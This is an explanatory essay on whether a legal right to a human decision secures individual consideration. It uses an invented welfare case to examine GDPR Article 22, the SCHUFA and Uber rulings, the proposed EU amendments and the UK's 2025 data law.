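# The right to a human decision and whether it secures individual consideration

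## What is a right to a human decision a right to?

A right to a human decision entitles a person to have a human make or review a consequential decision about them, such as one about a loan, a job, a welfare benefit or bail. As early as 1978, France barred its courts from judging anyone's conduct based on an automated personality profile. The best-known version today is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". American law has no general equivalent, though lawyers can find traces of one in the constitutional guarantees of jury trial and due process. Supporters often argue that only a human will consider the person as an individual. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, surveyed these laws in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) and concluded that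 no jurisdiction had defined precisely what the right entails.

It could entail quite different things, and an invented case helps to sort them out.

### One claimant, four arrangements

Ruth receives an out-of-work benefit. To keep it, she has to attend an appointment at the welfare office every two weeks, and the office's software counts the ones she misses. Missing three in a row is grounds for stopping her payment. Ruth has missed three because she was in hospital. The office's rules accept illness as a good reason for missing an appointment, so the correct decision is to keep paying her. But the software records only the dates and her absences, and has no field for reasons.

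Suppose the software decides alone. On the day of the third absence, it stops the payment and sends a letter. Ruth and her doctors know about the hospital stay, but nobody at the office does, and nobody there has to look at her case. If she rings from the ward, the clerk who answers learns about the stay but has no power to act on it. This is a solely automated decision, one that takes effect without a human assessing the person's case.

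Now suppose the software only recommends, and nothing happens until a caseworker presses a button. She has the authority to refuse, which would be an override (a human's departure from the machine's recommendation). She could also ring Ruth and find out about the hospital. But her screen shows three absences and a recommendation to stop the payment that fits them. If she has two hundred such screens to clear by the evening, she may well approve this one without assessing it, which is rubber-stamping. Even with time to spare, she may approve it out of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available information shows it to be wrong. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a taxonomy of human roles in AI systems, counts any mandatory sign-off as a human "in the loop", however routine, because the output cannot take effect without it. A human "on the loop" watches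 a process that would finish without her, and can step in. The distinction is useful for sorting systems, but Ruth can't learn from it whether the person in the loop looked at anything.

A caseworker can also make the decision herself, using the software's output as one input among several. Suppose the software scores Ruth as likely to miss her next appointment, and the caseworker has to interview her before deciding. The score is then decision support, which a human is meant to weigh. The interview also puts the caseworker, who has the power to act, in a good position to learn about Ruth's situation. She asks why Ruth stayed away, Ruth tells her, and the payments continue.

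The outcome still depends a good deal on whether Ruth can and will explain her circumstances. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) examined interviews of this kind in Australia, where a system of demerits and penalties enforces the conditions on unemployment benefits. It found that officers received only minimal, generic background information. In the examples reviewed, the job seeker's ability and willingness to explain personal circumstances to an officer they had never dealt with affected the outcome most. Between July and September 2024, 61% of findings that a person was not capable of meeting the requirements rested on newly disclosed information. The interviews were useful because officers learned things they had not known, but they help less when a claimant is too ill or too wary to talk.

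In the remaining arrangement the software decides, and Ruth gets a human review if she asks for one. Human review means that a person re-examines what a machine has decided or proposed. The reviewer can learn everything from Ruth's request and restore the payment, but nobody learns anything until she asks, and in the meantime she has no money. She also has to find out that she can ask. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the template letter for cancelling an Australian job seeker's payment gave no detailed reasons and put the information about review in small print at the end.

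A claimant can die before an appeal is decided. NPR's *'Automating Inequality'* (2018), an interview with the political scientist Virginia Eubanks about her book on automated welfare systems, recounts the case of Omega Young in Indiana. In the autumn of 2008 Young had to attend an appointment to renew her Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. She had ovarian cancer, and she rang the local office to say that she was in hospital. The state cut her off anyway, for "failure to cooperate". She died on 1 March 2009 and won her appeal the next day. The office had known from the start that she was in hospital, but this changed the outcome only on appeal.

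### Three different promises

A right to a human decision might promise any of three separate goods: that a human decides, that someone considers the individual case, or that the decision is correct. The stories that make people want this right tend to include all three. Huq retells one from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil about Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her in error. One conscientious person looked into her result and found the mistake.

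Governments also conflate human decisions with individual consideration. After the Ombudsman's findings, Australia announced $44 million for its benefit compliance system. According to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026), most of it was to go towards "human decision-makers", so that recipients' "individual circumstances will be comprehensively considered".

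A person may decide a case without considering it individually or reaching the right result. When the caseworker with two hundred screens approves the recommendation, a human has decided Ruth's case, but nobody has considered it and the result is wrong.

Consideration can also happen without a human decision. A clerk might take Ruth's call, read her discharge letter and type a careful note recommending that the office keep paying her. The software, which does not use notes, then stops the payment. Ruth has had individual consideration, which means attention to the relevant facts of her case, including facts that no rule or data field covers, but the clerk who gave it had no say in the outcome.

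The office can also get Ruth's case right without anyone looking at it. If whoever set up the software had chosen four missed appointments instead of three, she would have kept her benefit, but no human would have decided that she should, and no one would have known that she was ill. The first two goods together don't guarantee the third either. A conscientious caseworker could read the discharge letter, get one of the dates wrong, conclude that the hospital stay explains only two of the absences, and stop the payment.

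Something close to the caseworker's rubber stamp happened in Australia on a large scale. Until April 2022, an officer who found that a job seeker in the final penalty stage had no reasonable excuse for a third failure had to cancel the payment. Parliament then replaced "must" with "may", so officers also had to ask whether cancellation was the right response to this person's failure. Someone who missed a morning appointment but turned up later the same day, for instance, might have no excuse and still not deserve to lose four weeks' income. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the agencies changed neither their procedures nor their software. When an officer recorded that there was no reasonable excuse, the system still cancelled the payment at once. This happened to 964 people before the department paused such cancellations in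 July 2024. In each case a human had decided whether there was an excuse, but not whether to cancel the payment.

The department later reviewed those cases and by December 2025 had recommended immediate compensation for 651 people. It apparently thought it owed nothing to the other three hundred or so, although the Commonwealth Ombudsman judged its approach to compensation neither fair nor reasonable. Some of those cancellations might have survived proper consideration, but they were still unlawful because the law required an official to exercise the discretion, even where the result was defensible.

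Correctness is also ambiguous. A promise that the decision about Ruth will be correct is much stronger than a promise that the system will be accurate. Huq observes that when American courts treat accuracy as part of due process, they mean the accuracy of the whole procedure, which has to keep the risk of error acceptably low across all cases. Software that wrongly stopped one payment in a thousand might pass that test even if one of those payments was Ruth's.

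### Ways of writing the right

A legislature can give Ruth a right to a human decision in several forms, which differ mostly in how much she has to do herself.

Under a ban on solely automated decisions, the office may not let software stop payments on its own, whether or not anyone complains. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reads Article 22 as, in principle, such a ban. A ban helps someone in a hospital bed even if she doesn't know it exists. But the office can comply by hiring a caseworker to approve whatever the software recommends. Lawmakers try to prevent this by requiring meaningful human involvement, which roughly means involvement by someone who has the authority, competence, information and time to change the result and who uses them. The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if it lacks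 such involvement. The Act permits most solely automated decisions, so this definition determines which decisions need safeguards. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) reports that critics of the Act complain of ambiguity and of an incentive to add token humans.

Under an opt-out, the software decides Ruth's case unless she withdraws from it. Huq reads Article 22, on its face, as an opt-out of quite general scope, so lawyers disagree even about which form the most famous example takes. To help Ruth, the opt-out would have to reach the welfare office before her third missed appointment, and few people would think to send one before a hospital stay.

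Review on request turns the last of Ruth's four arrangements into an entitlement. The Online Privacy Act, an American bill from 2019, would have required a reasonable mechanism for requesting human review of automated decisions with foreseeable and significant privacy harms. This form is probably the cheapest for the office because only the people who ask need a reviewer, but they don't always have the strongest cases.

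Finally, the law can require a human alternative from the start, so that Ruth could have dealt with a caseworker throughout. The criminal jury is an old example, if one reads the right to a jury as a right to human judgment. In *The Right To Be Free From Automation*, the political theorist Ziyaad Bhorat argues for a broader right. Bhorat wants people to sit "at the apex" of decisions that materially affect them, with ways to challenge automated decisions and alternatives to them, partly in case the technology fails. Such a right governs staffing as much as procedure, because claimants can choose a caseworker only if the state still employs caseworkers. Indiana replaced about 1,500 local caseworkers with online forms and regional call centres.

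### Explanation, hearing and contest

Ruth might hold other rights against the office that sound much the same and would help her differently.

A right to an explanation would get Ruth an account of how the decision was made. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the version in the EU's AI Act, which lets people affected by certain high-risk systems demand a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The office could truthfully reply that the software counts absences, that Ruth had three, and that three is the limit, but she would still have no money.

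A right to be heard would let her put the hospital stay on record. American due process generally requires notice and some kind of hearing, and Huq thinks a hearing is arguably hard to make sense of without a natural person to listen to the arguments or read the papers. If he is right, a right to be heard requires a human listener. That listener need not be the one who decides, as in the example of the clerk with the careful note.

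A right to contest the decision would oblige the office to deal with Ruth's claim that it was wrong. In principle, the office could do so without a human deciding anything. Ruth could upload her discharge letter, a second program could check the dates, and the payments could resume. The British Act accordingly lists receiving information, making representations, obtaining human intervention and contesting the decision as separate safeguards. The GDPR also lists human intervention separately from expressing one's view and contesting the decision.

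In practice the rights depend on each other. Ruth can hardly contest a decision without knowing its grounds, and a reviewer who never hears from her can consider only the three absences. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) makes a related criticism of the literature on human oversight, which concentrates on whether the judge, physician or caseworker exercises sound judgment alongside the machine. The paper also considers whether the person affected has room to understand, question and reshape the decision, since Ruth could lack that room even with an excellent caseworker.

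### When the human comes in

Huq denies that software can decide alone, though this has seemed obvious so far. People choose the type of model and how to build it. They select the data from which it learns, label much of that data and tune the results, and others maintain the system afterwards. He was writing about machine learning, but the point also holds for a program that counts to three. Somebody picked the number, and somebody decided to record absences without recording reasons. Huq allowed that technology might one day reduce this involvement, but even after a large reduction, somebody would still have chosen to put the software in charge of Ruth's benefit.

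If a right to a human decision required only some human element in the decision, it would have been satisfied when the software cut Ruth off. Huq concludes that the right has content only if it requires human judgment at a particular moment, after the machine has classified the person. He likens this question of timing to the legal distinction between rules, whose content is set before anyone acts, and standards, whose content is set afterwards. "Stop the payment after three absences" is a rule. "Stop the payment if she had no good reason to stay away" is closer to a standard, and somebody has to apply it to Ruth after the absences.

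Huq then asks why the later moment should matter so much. He warns that without a good answer, the right amounts to something like an aesthetic preference. The natural answer is that the people who chose the number three could know that claimants sometimes fall ill, but not that Ruth would. That is a reason to want someone there afterwards, though the designers could also have added a field for illness. Huq himself would prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision".

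Even once the timing is settled, it is unclear what a human who reviews the decision afterwards has to do. Huq points out that the GDPR does not define meaningful review, which could mean reconsidering the decision on its merits or merely checking that the procedure was followed. A reviewer who checks only the procedure will confirm that Ruth missed three appointments and that the software counted them correctly. To restore her payment, the reviewer has to ask why she missed them.

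## What does Article 22 of the GDPR give a person?

Article 22 protects people from serious decisions that a machine makes on its own. It allows such decisions in three situations, and in two of those it entitles the person to have a human intervene, state their view and contest the result. Much of the legal argument is about whether a human who had some part in a decision did enough to take it outside the article.

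### From a French law to a European one

France's data law of 1978 followed a public outcry over SAFARI, a government plan to link the state's files on each person through one identification number. The law banned courts from using automated personality profiles in their decisions, but officials and private firms could use them as long as a profile was not the sole basis of a decision. People could also find out and dispute the data and reasoning behind automated results that an organisation used against them.

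European law adopted the looser version, with "sole" in it. Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which the GDPR replaced, required member states to grant people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. The processing had to be meant to evaluate the person, for instance their creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work.

In the 1990 explanatory memorandum to its first draft, the European Commission noted that powerful institutions were using extensive profiles of individuals. It feared that a person they judged solely on a "data shadow" would lose the capacity to influence the decision. This objection to being excluded from the decision would hold even if the data shadow were perfectly accurate, and a welfare office could largely address it by letting Ruth speak.

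When the Commission revised the draft in 1992, it added a different worry. Because a machine's results look objective and incontrovertible, a human decision maker may give them too much weight and abdicate responsibility. This is close to what is now called automation bias. But the drafters kept the word "solely", and a decision by someone who defers to a machine still involves a human. The rule therefore doesn't obviously cover the danger they had described, and regulators and courts have since had to work out how broadly they can interpret it.

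The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, kept the rule with some changes. Article 22 covers automated processing "including profiling", which suggests that the processing need not evaluate anyone's personality or prospects. A program that only counts Ruth's absences therefore seems to fall within it. The GDPR also added an exception for explicit consent, named the safeguards a person should have, and let regulators fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the rule.

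### What counts as a serious effect

Article 22 applies if there is a decision about a person, the decision is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects for the person or affects them in a "similarly significant" way. The third condition has caused the least trouble.

The main guidance comes from the Article 29 Working Party, the group of national regulators that advised on EU data protection law until 2018. It issued its guidelines on automated decisions in 2017 and revised them in February 2018, and its successor, the European Data Protection Board, has endorsed them. The guidelines give being denied a social benefit, having a contract cancelled and being refused entry to a country as examples of legal effects, so the stopping of Ruth's payment clearly qualifies.

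The Working Party judged whether an effect is similarly significant by considering whether the decision seriously affects someone's circumstances or choices, whether its impact is lasting, and whether it leads to exclusion or discrimination. Decisions about credit, jobs, health services and education can all meet this test. Most targeted advertising doesn't, though the Working Party thought it might if, for example, a company kept showing advertisements for high-interest loans to people already in financial difficulty.

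Article 22 can cover simple software as well as sophisticated systems. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, in the trade publication PPC Land, points out that the analysis depends on whether an output has a consequence for a person, not on whether anyone calls the system artificial intelligence. The Working Party's examples include a speeding fine based purely on camera evidence.

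### When a score is already a decision

It is harder to say which step in a process is the decision. In credit scoring, for example, one company calculates the score and another refuses the loan.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will meet their payment obligations and supplies this score to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, known in the court papers as OQ, after receiving information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only informed its clients, who made the decisions themselves. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, and OQ sued.

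SCHUFA's argument had support in German case law. In 2014 the Federal Court of Justice took the view, under the older directive, that scoring involved an automated decision only if the business using the score acted on it without further examining the substance. If a human still had to make the final decision, the court regarded the score as only preparation for it.

The administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the EU Court of Justice whether the same was true under the GDPR. In December 2023, the Court ruled that it was not (case C-634/21). When a credit agency automatically produces a score and a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person, producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22.

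The Court gave "decision" a broad meaning. The GDPR does not define the word, but its preamble mentions the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and the Court thought it could cover many acts that affect a person, including the calculation of their solvency. Nobody disputed that a program had calculated the score. The Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score led a bank to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case, so the score affected OQ significantly even though another company sent the refusal.

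The Court also worried that splitting the work between two companies could leave a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could ask the bank how the score worked, but the bank would not know, because SCHUFA had kept the formula to itself. SCHUFA knew the formula but would not have to explain it, because it would not have made a decision.

The ruling partly addresses the danger that the Commission described in 1992. A bank clerk may well have signed OQ's refusal, but the Court looked at how closely refusals followed scores, not at how carefully any clerk had read the file. If Ruth's office bought a risk score from an outside company and its caseworkers nearly always acted on it, the company's score could count as an automated decision even if a caseworker handled every file.

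The Court worked from a finding of near-automatic refusal and set no threshold for what counts as "strongly". A lender who gives the score a third of the weight, and also looks at income and savings, might fall on either side of the line. It would also be odd if a score became a decision simply because it was accurate. Suppose conscientious loan officers examine every file and agree with the score 95% of the time because it is usually right. Their refusals would follow the scores almost as closely as those of officers who never opened a file. The Court did not have to distinguish between these two groups.

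Other authorities have since applied Article 22 to credit checks. According to PPC Land, Austria's data protection authority found in September 2025 that automated credit scoring indicators were unlawful under the article, and in August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar firm that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes.

### A ban or a right to object

The judgment also settled, at least for practical purposes, an argument about whether Article 22 is an opt-out, as Huq read it in 2020, or a ban, as other lawyers and the Working Party thought.

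The wording and placement of Article 22 support reading it as an opt-out rather than a ban. It grants a "right not to be subject to" a decision, appears in the chapter on the rights of the individual, and shares a section heading with the right to object. The EU's directive on police data, adopted at the same time as the GDPR, expressly requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions, which suggests that the legislature would have used similar language in Article 22 if it had wanted a ban.

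But the opt-out reading is hard to reconcile with the exceptions, one of which allows automated decisions with the person's explicit consent. If firms could automate decisions until somebody objected, they would have no need to ask for consent, and a person who objected would hardly be consenting. The GDPR's preamble also describes when such decisions "should be allowed", which makes little sense unless they are otherwise forbidden. The Working Party added the practical point that a ban protects people who take no action.

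In the SCHUFA case the Court called Article 22 a prohibition in principle, which can be breached even if the person affected doesn't invoke it. This reading is far more useful to someone in Ruth's position. PPC Land reports that in a survey published by the Dutch data protection authority in April 2026, nearly two in five residents of the Netherlands did not know they had a right to human intervention in automated decisions.

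Breaking a ban has consequences only if someone notices and complains, and most of the cases that have reached a court began with a complaint from an individual.

### How much a human has to do

The Working Party warned that organisations cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating" human involvement. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles and has no actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated.

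Under the guidelines, human involvement counts only if it is more than a token gesture. The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all relevant data. The Working Party also told organisations assessing a system's risks to record how far humans are involved and at what stage.

The caseworker with two hundred screens fairly clearly fails the test. She has the authority to refuse the recommendation and is probably competent enough to do so. But she sees only three absences, so she can't consider all the relevant data, and if she approves whatever appears, she has no influence on the result. The case is less clear if she rings one claimant in twenty. The guidelines refer to oversight of "the decision", which suggests that each case needs its own assessment, and that ringing one claimant doesn't make her approval of the other nineteen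 meaningful oversight.

The Dutch authority went further in March 2025, when it opened a consultation on draft guidance on meaningful human intervention. According to PPC Land's summary, the draft requires assessors to have genuine authority to overrule the algorithm and to use it when warranted. The second requirement matters because an organisation can easily prove that its staff have a "reject" button, but it needs records of actual cases to show that they press it when they should.

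After the ride-hailing company Uber accused some of its drivers of fraud and cut off their accounts, the drivers argued in the Amsterdam district court that an algorithm had dismissed them. Uber replied that specialist employees at its risk department in Kraków had investigated, and that two of them had to agree before a driver lost an account permanently. In March 2021 the court accepted Uber's explanation and held that Article 22 did not apply.

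The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. Although two employees had signed off on the decisions, the court found that Uber had not shown their part was much more than symbolic. Uber had given too little information about their qualifications and knowledge, and they had not spoken to the drivers in person.

The court also sensibly put the burden of proof on Uber. A driver can't find out what a reviewer in Kraków did with a file, while Uber could have produced the evidence if it existed. The judgment shows that a company loses if it can't demonstrate that its reviewers did more than rubber-stamp the cases, but it does not establish that Uber's reviewers actually rubber-stamped them.

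On the same day, the court ruled on drivers' requests for information from Uber and from Ola, a rival founded in India. One disputed practice was Ola's automatic deduction of money from drivers' earnings for trips its system classified as invalid. The Amsterdam courts treated these deductions as automated decisions and required Ola to explain the logic behind them. Nobody had been dismissed and the sums could be small, so the threshold for a significant effect may be lower at work than the Working Party's examples suggest.

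### The fine on Uber

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000 in a much larger case. That case rested on the simpler finding that no human had taken part at all.

According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case began when 171 French drivers complained to the CNIL, France's data protection authority, through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation. The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, and under the GDPR one national regulator leads a cross-border case. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) dates the complaint to 2020, with additions in 2021. The complaint had already led to fines of €10 million in December 2023, for failing to inform drivers,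 and €290 million in July 2024, for sending their data outside the European Union.

The new decision concerned events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems monitored how drivers behaved and how customers rated them. When the software flagged possible fraud, or when ratings fell too low, it temporarily deactivated the driver's account. The suspected frauds included taking needless detours to raise the fare and accepting trips with no intention of completing them. The regulator found that the software deactivated the account permanently if the driver's ratings stayed low. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were deactivated.

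According to the CNIL, the Dutch authority classed both kinds of deactivation as automated individual decisions because of the "complete absence of human intervention". It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions, which breached the separate duty under Article 13 to inform people when collecting their data. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said in a statement quoted by PPC Land, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being."

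Uber contests both the facts and the size of the fine. Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports that the company told Reuters its policies include human review and let drivers dispute suspensions. Uber said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it did not make them permanent without human review. It also said that it had never automated permanent deactivations over low ratings, contradicting the regulator. It called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, with 126 in Europe losing their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

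DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (2026) gives a slightly different version, in which Uber said it "no longer" permanently deactivated accounts through automated systems alone. This would imply that it once did. The difference may come from a journalist's paraphrase, but it concerns one of the main facts in dispute.

Even if Uber is right about permanent deactivations, Article 22 may still cover the temporary ones. Uber describes these as usually brief, which bears on whether they affected drivers significantly, as Article 22 requires. Losing a month's work affects a driver more than losing an afternoon's, but neither Uber's description nor the published summaries of the decision show how many suspensions were short and how many were long. The figure of 126 covers only low ratings in a single year, so it doesn't show how many drivers the fraud software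 suspended.

The amount reflects Uber's size more than the number of drivers. The Dutch authority based the fine on Uber's 2025 turnover, which PPC Land gives as about €44.5 billion. The fine is roughly 1.85% of that, a little under half the maximum. The regulator says Uber has stopped the practices. Uber has appealed, and the European Data Protection Board stated on 8 October 2026 that there was no final judicial decision. Courts often reduce or annul fines of this kind on appeal. A May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land found that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced up to then had been annulled in court or was still being contested.

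The decision sets a narrower precedent than the size of the fine suggests, because the regulator found no human involvement and so did not have to rule on how much would have been enough. A platform that responds by hiring reviewers to look at each deactivation would satisfy Verdier's sentence, but it might still lose before the Amsterdam Court of Appeal. Recruitment may produce harder cases, since employers often use both a ranking program and a recruiter. Europe's data protection authorities plan a joint enforcement action on automated recruitment for 2027.

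### When the machine may decide alone

Article 22 permits a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent.

The Working Party read "necessary" strictly. Automation is not necessary if the organisation could achieve the same goal by effective and less intrusive means. It might be necessary, for example, when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications for one post and can't practically find suitable candidates without first using software to sift out irrelevant applications. A human may never look at the applications the software rejects unless the applicants ask.

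Consent is also a problem where automated decisions matter most. The GDPR requires that people give it freely, and European regulators doubt that employees can usually refuse an employer without fear of the consequences. The same applies to a claimant dealing with a welfare office. If Ruth had to tick a consent box to receive her benefit, her consent would hardly be free.

A public body is more likely to rely on a law that authorises the decision. Such a law must contain "suitable measures" to protect the person, but Article 22 doesn't specify them. It guarantees at least human intervention, a chance to state one's view and a chance to contest the decision, but only for decisions that rest on a contract or on consent. So if Ruth lived in an EU country whose parliament had authorised the software, her right to a human would depend on the safeguards that parliament had written into the law.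 The preamble to the GDPR recommends the same safeguards in every case, but a preamble guides how a law is interpreted and isn't binding by itself.

Article 22 further limits automated decisions based on sensitive data, which includes health data. An organisation may make them only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and it needs suitable safeguards in both cases. This complicates one remedy for Ruth's situation, which was to add a field for illness to the software. The office would then be making automated decisions on health data, and would face stricter conditions than it did when its program held no data about her except her absences.

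### What the safeguards are worth

When a machine lawfully makes a decision about someone under a contract or with their consent, that person can obtain human intervention "on the part of the controller", the organisation responsible for the data. The reviewer may therefore work for the company that made the decision, and the article does not require the reviewer to be independent. The Working Party asked for a reviewer who has the authority and ability to change the decision and who thoroughly assesses all the relevant data, including anything the person adds. That last requirement comes close to individual consideration because it obliges the reviewer to deal with facts that the software had no field for.

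Article 22 doesn't suspend a decision while the organisation handles a request for review. The GDPR generally gives the organisation one month to tell the person what it has done about the request, and lets it extend the deadline for complex cases. The person also has no right to a different result, so a reviewer who reads everything and confirms the automated decision has complied.

Article 22 does not list an explanation among its safeguards. The GDPR's preamble mentions one, and soon after the regulation's adoption scholars disagreed over whether people had a right to it. The EU Court of Justice answered this question in February 2025 in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22).

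A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit information company, had assessed the customer's credit automatically and found it insufficient. The customer asked how the assessment worked, but Dun & Bradstreet objected that this was a trade secret. An Austrian court held that the company had not explained enough. When the customer tried to have that ruling enforced, the Vienna city authorities decided that the company had already met its obligation. The dispute went back to court, and from there to the Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg.

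The Court based its answer on Article 15 of the GDPR, under which people can request "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. It held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because an ordinary person could not use either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different outcome.

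Such an explanation is easy to give for a program like the one in Ruth's case. Her payments would have continued with two absences instead of three, and knowing this would show her what to dispute. The Court held that people have the right to know the logic so that they can express their view and contest the decision, which they can't do effectively if they don't understand the reasons. An honest explanation is harder to give for a model that combines hundreds of variables, since many different changes could each have altered the result and the company chooses which ones to mention.

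Trade secrecy can limit the right but does not defeat it. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a secret, it must give the information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also rejected a national rule that would generally deny access whenever disclosure endangered a trade secret. So a person like OQ can learn more than the German courts allowed in 2014, though perhaps not the weights in the formula.

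In November 2025, according to PPC Land, a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain how it had calculated an individual score.

### The proposal to rewrite the article

The European Commission proposed to loosen Article 22 while regulators were enforcing it more firmly. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law published on 19 November 2025, would have replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them.

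The Commission kept the same three conditions and allowed automated decisions only where one of them held, so all others are still forbidden. On its face, then, the criticism that the text ends the ban is a little too strong. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to move away from a general prohibition and make automated decisions easier. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, likewise described the text as a shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

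The more important change was to the exception for contracts. PPC Land notes that the proposal explicitly allowed a solely automated decision to count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. On the Working Party's strict reading, by contrast, a workable human alternative is a good reason to find that automation is unnecessary. Since a human can make nearly any decision about a contract, given enough time and staff, the change would have removed one of the main obstacles to automating decisions about loans, insurance and platform work.

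PPC Land also suggests, perhaps rightly, that the proposed text would have changed the analysis of Uber's conduct, but it is not clear that Uber would have won. The company would still have had to show that deactivating drivers automatically was necessary for its contracts with them, and to offer those drivers human intervention and a way to contest the decision. It would also have had to inform them properly, which the regulator found it had not done.

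The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, seems to have had little interest in the change. Its presidency circulated a revised draft, the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), on 20 February 2026. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed the apparent removal of several of the Commission's amendments, including the changes to the structure of Article 22.

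The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the negotiating position that the member states agreed on 21 October 2026. Accounts of that position cover personal data, scientific research, cookies and AI training at some length, but neither the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* nor The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* mentions automated decisions. The omission fits the February draft, and a return to the Commission's version would probably have attracted comment. But short summaries leave a lot out, so the omission is weak evidence that the member states left every word of Article 22 alone.

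The Council has to negotiate the matter with the European Parliament. On 24 November 2026 those talks still depended on Parliament adopting its own position, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* relays an account of the likely divisions in Parliament. Most members of the centre-right European People's Party have tended to favour looser digital rules, the centre-left has pushed to keep the present ones, and far-right groups have increasingly opposed the proposals. The existing article applies until the institutions agree.

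### When a human decides badly

Suppose the welfare office follows all this guidance and gives Ruth's file to an experienced caseworker with full authority and plenty of time. The caseworker still misreads a date in the discharge letter and stops the payment. The caseworker's involvement was meaningful by any of the tests above, so the decision was not solely automated and Article 22 does not apply to it.

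Ruth then loses the protection of the ban and also the rights to human intervention, to state her view and to contest the decision, which apply only to automated decisions. If she had consented to an automated decision and the software had made the same mistake, she could have demanded that a human review it. Because a human made the mistake, she has to rely on whatever appeal the benefits law provides. She can still use the rest of the GDPR to see her data and have inaccurate data corrected, but the data here were accurate and the caseworker drew the wrong conclusion from them.

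The same is true if the caseworker is prejudiced, or if she overrides a correct recommendation to keep paying. The SCHUFA ruling extends the article to cases where humans rely heavily on a score, but not to cases where they use their own judgment and get it wrong. An organisation can therefore avoid Article 22 by employing capable people who make the decisions themselves, and it never has to show that they decide better than the software did.

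## How do other laws require a human to decide or review?

Other laws require a human at different stages. Britain now lets software make most decisions alone and gives people a human reviewer afterwards, while new EU rules for platform workers require a human to make the most damaging decisions. For someone in Ruth's position, it matters how she reaches a human and what that human has to do.

### Permission with safeguards

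The UK kept most elements of Article 22 but now generally allows the automated decisions that the article restricts. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the article in the UK GDPR, Britain's version of the regulation, with Articles 22A to 22D. An organisation that provides the Act's four safeguards, including human intervention, may now let software make a significant decision about someone. The main restriction concerns sensitive data, where conditions much like those in Article 22 still apply. The Act's Commencement No. 6 Regulations (2026) brought the change into force on 5 February 2026 and left earlier decisions under the old rules.

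In Britain, Ruth would have to ask for a human to review her case. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, sets out the process in its draft guidance, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026). The office that made the decision must tell her how to challenge it when it gives her the decision, and it has a month to act on her request, or three if the request is complex. The reviewer should have the authority to change the result, see the original facts and consider any new evidence Ruth supplies, including the discharge letter. As under Article 22, the decision is not put on hold while she waits.

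She has these rights only if the decision lacked "meaningful human involvement". The Act does not define that phrase, but it requires organisations to consider how far a decision relies on profiling, and it lets the government specify by regulation what qualifies. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a human must review each decision before it takes effect, and must have the training to understand the system and the discretion to depart from it. Spot checks, such as ringing one claimant in twenty, are not enough because some people's cases are never reviewed.

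The ICO found this pattern in recruitment. Most of the employers in its *Meaningful human involvement* believed that their software only supported decisions. In one case study, a manager was trained to review every candidate's score but concentrated on the "green" candidates and only glanced at the "red" ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button to reject them. Two applicants for the same job, assessed through the same system, could therefore have different rights, and the rejected applicant would have to find out how little attention her application had received before she could claim hers.

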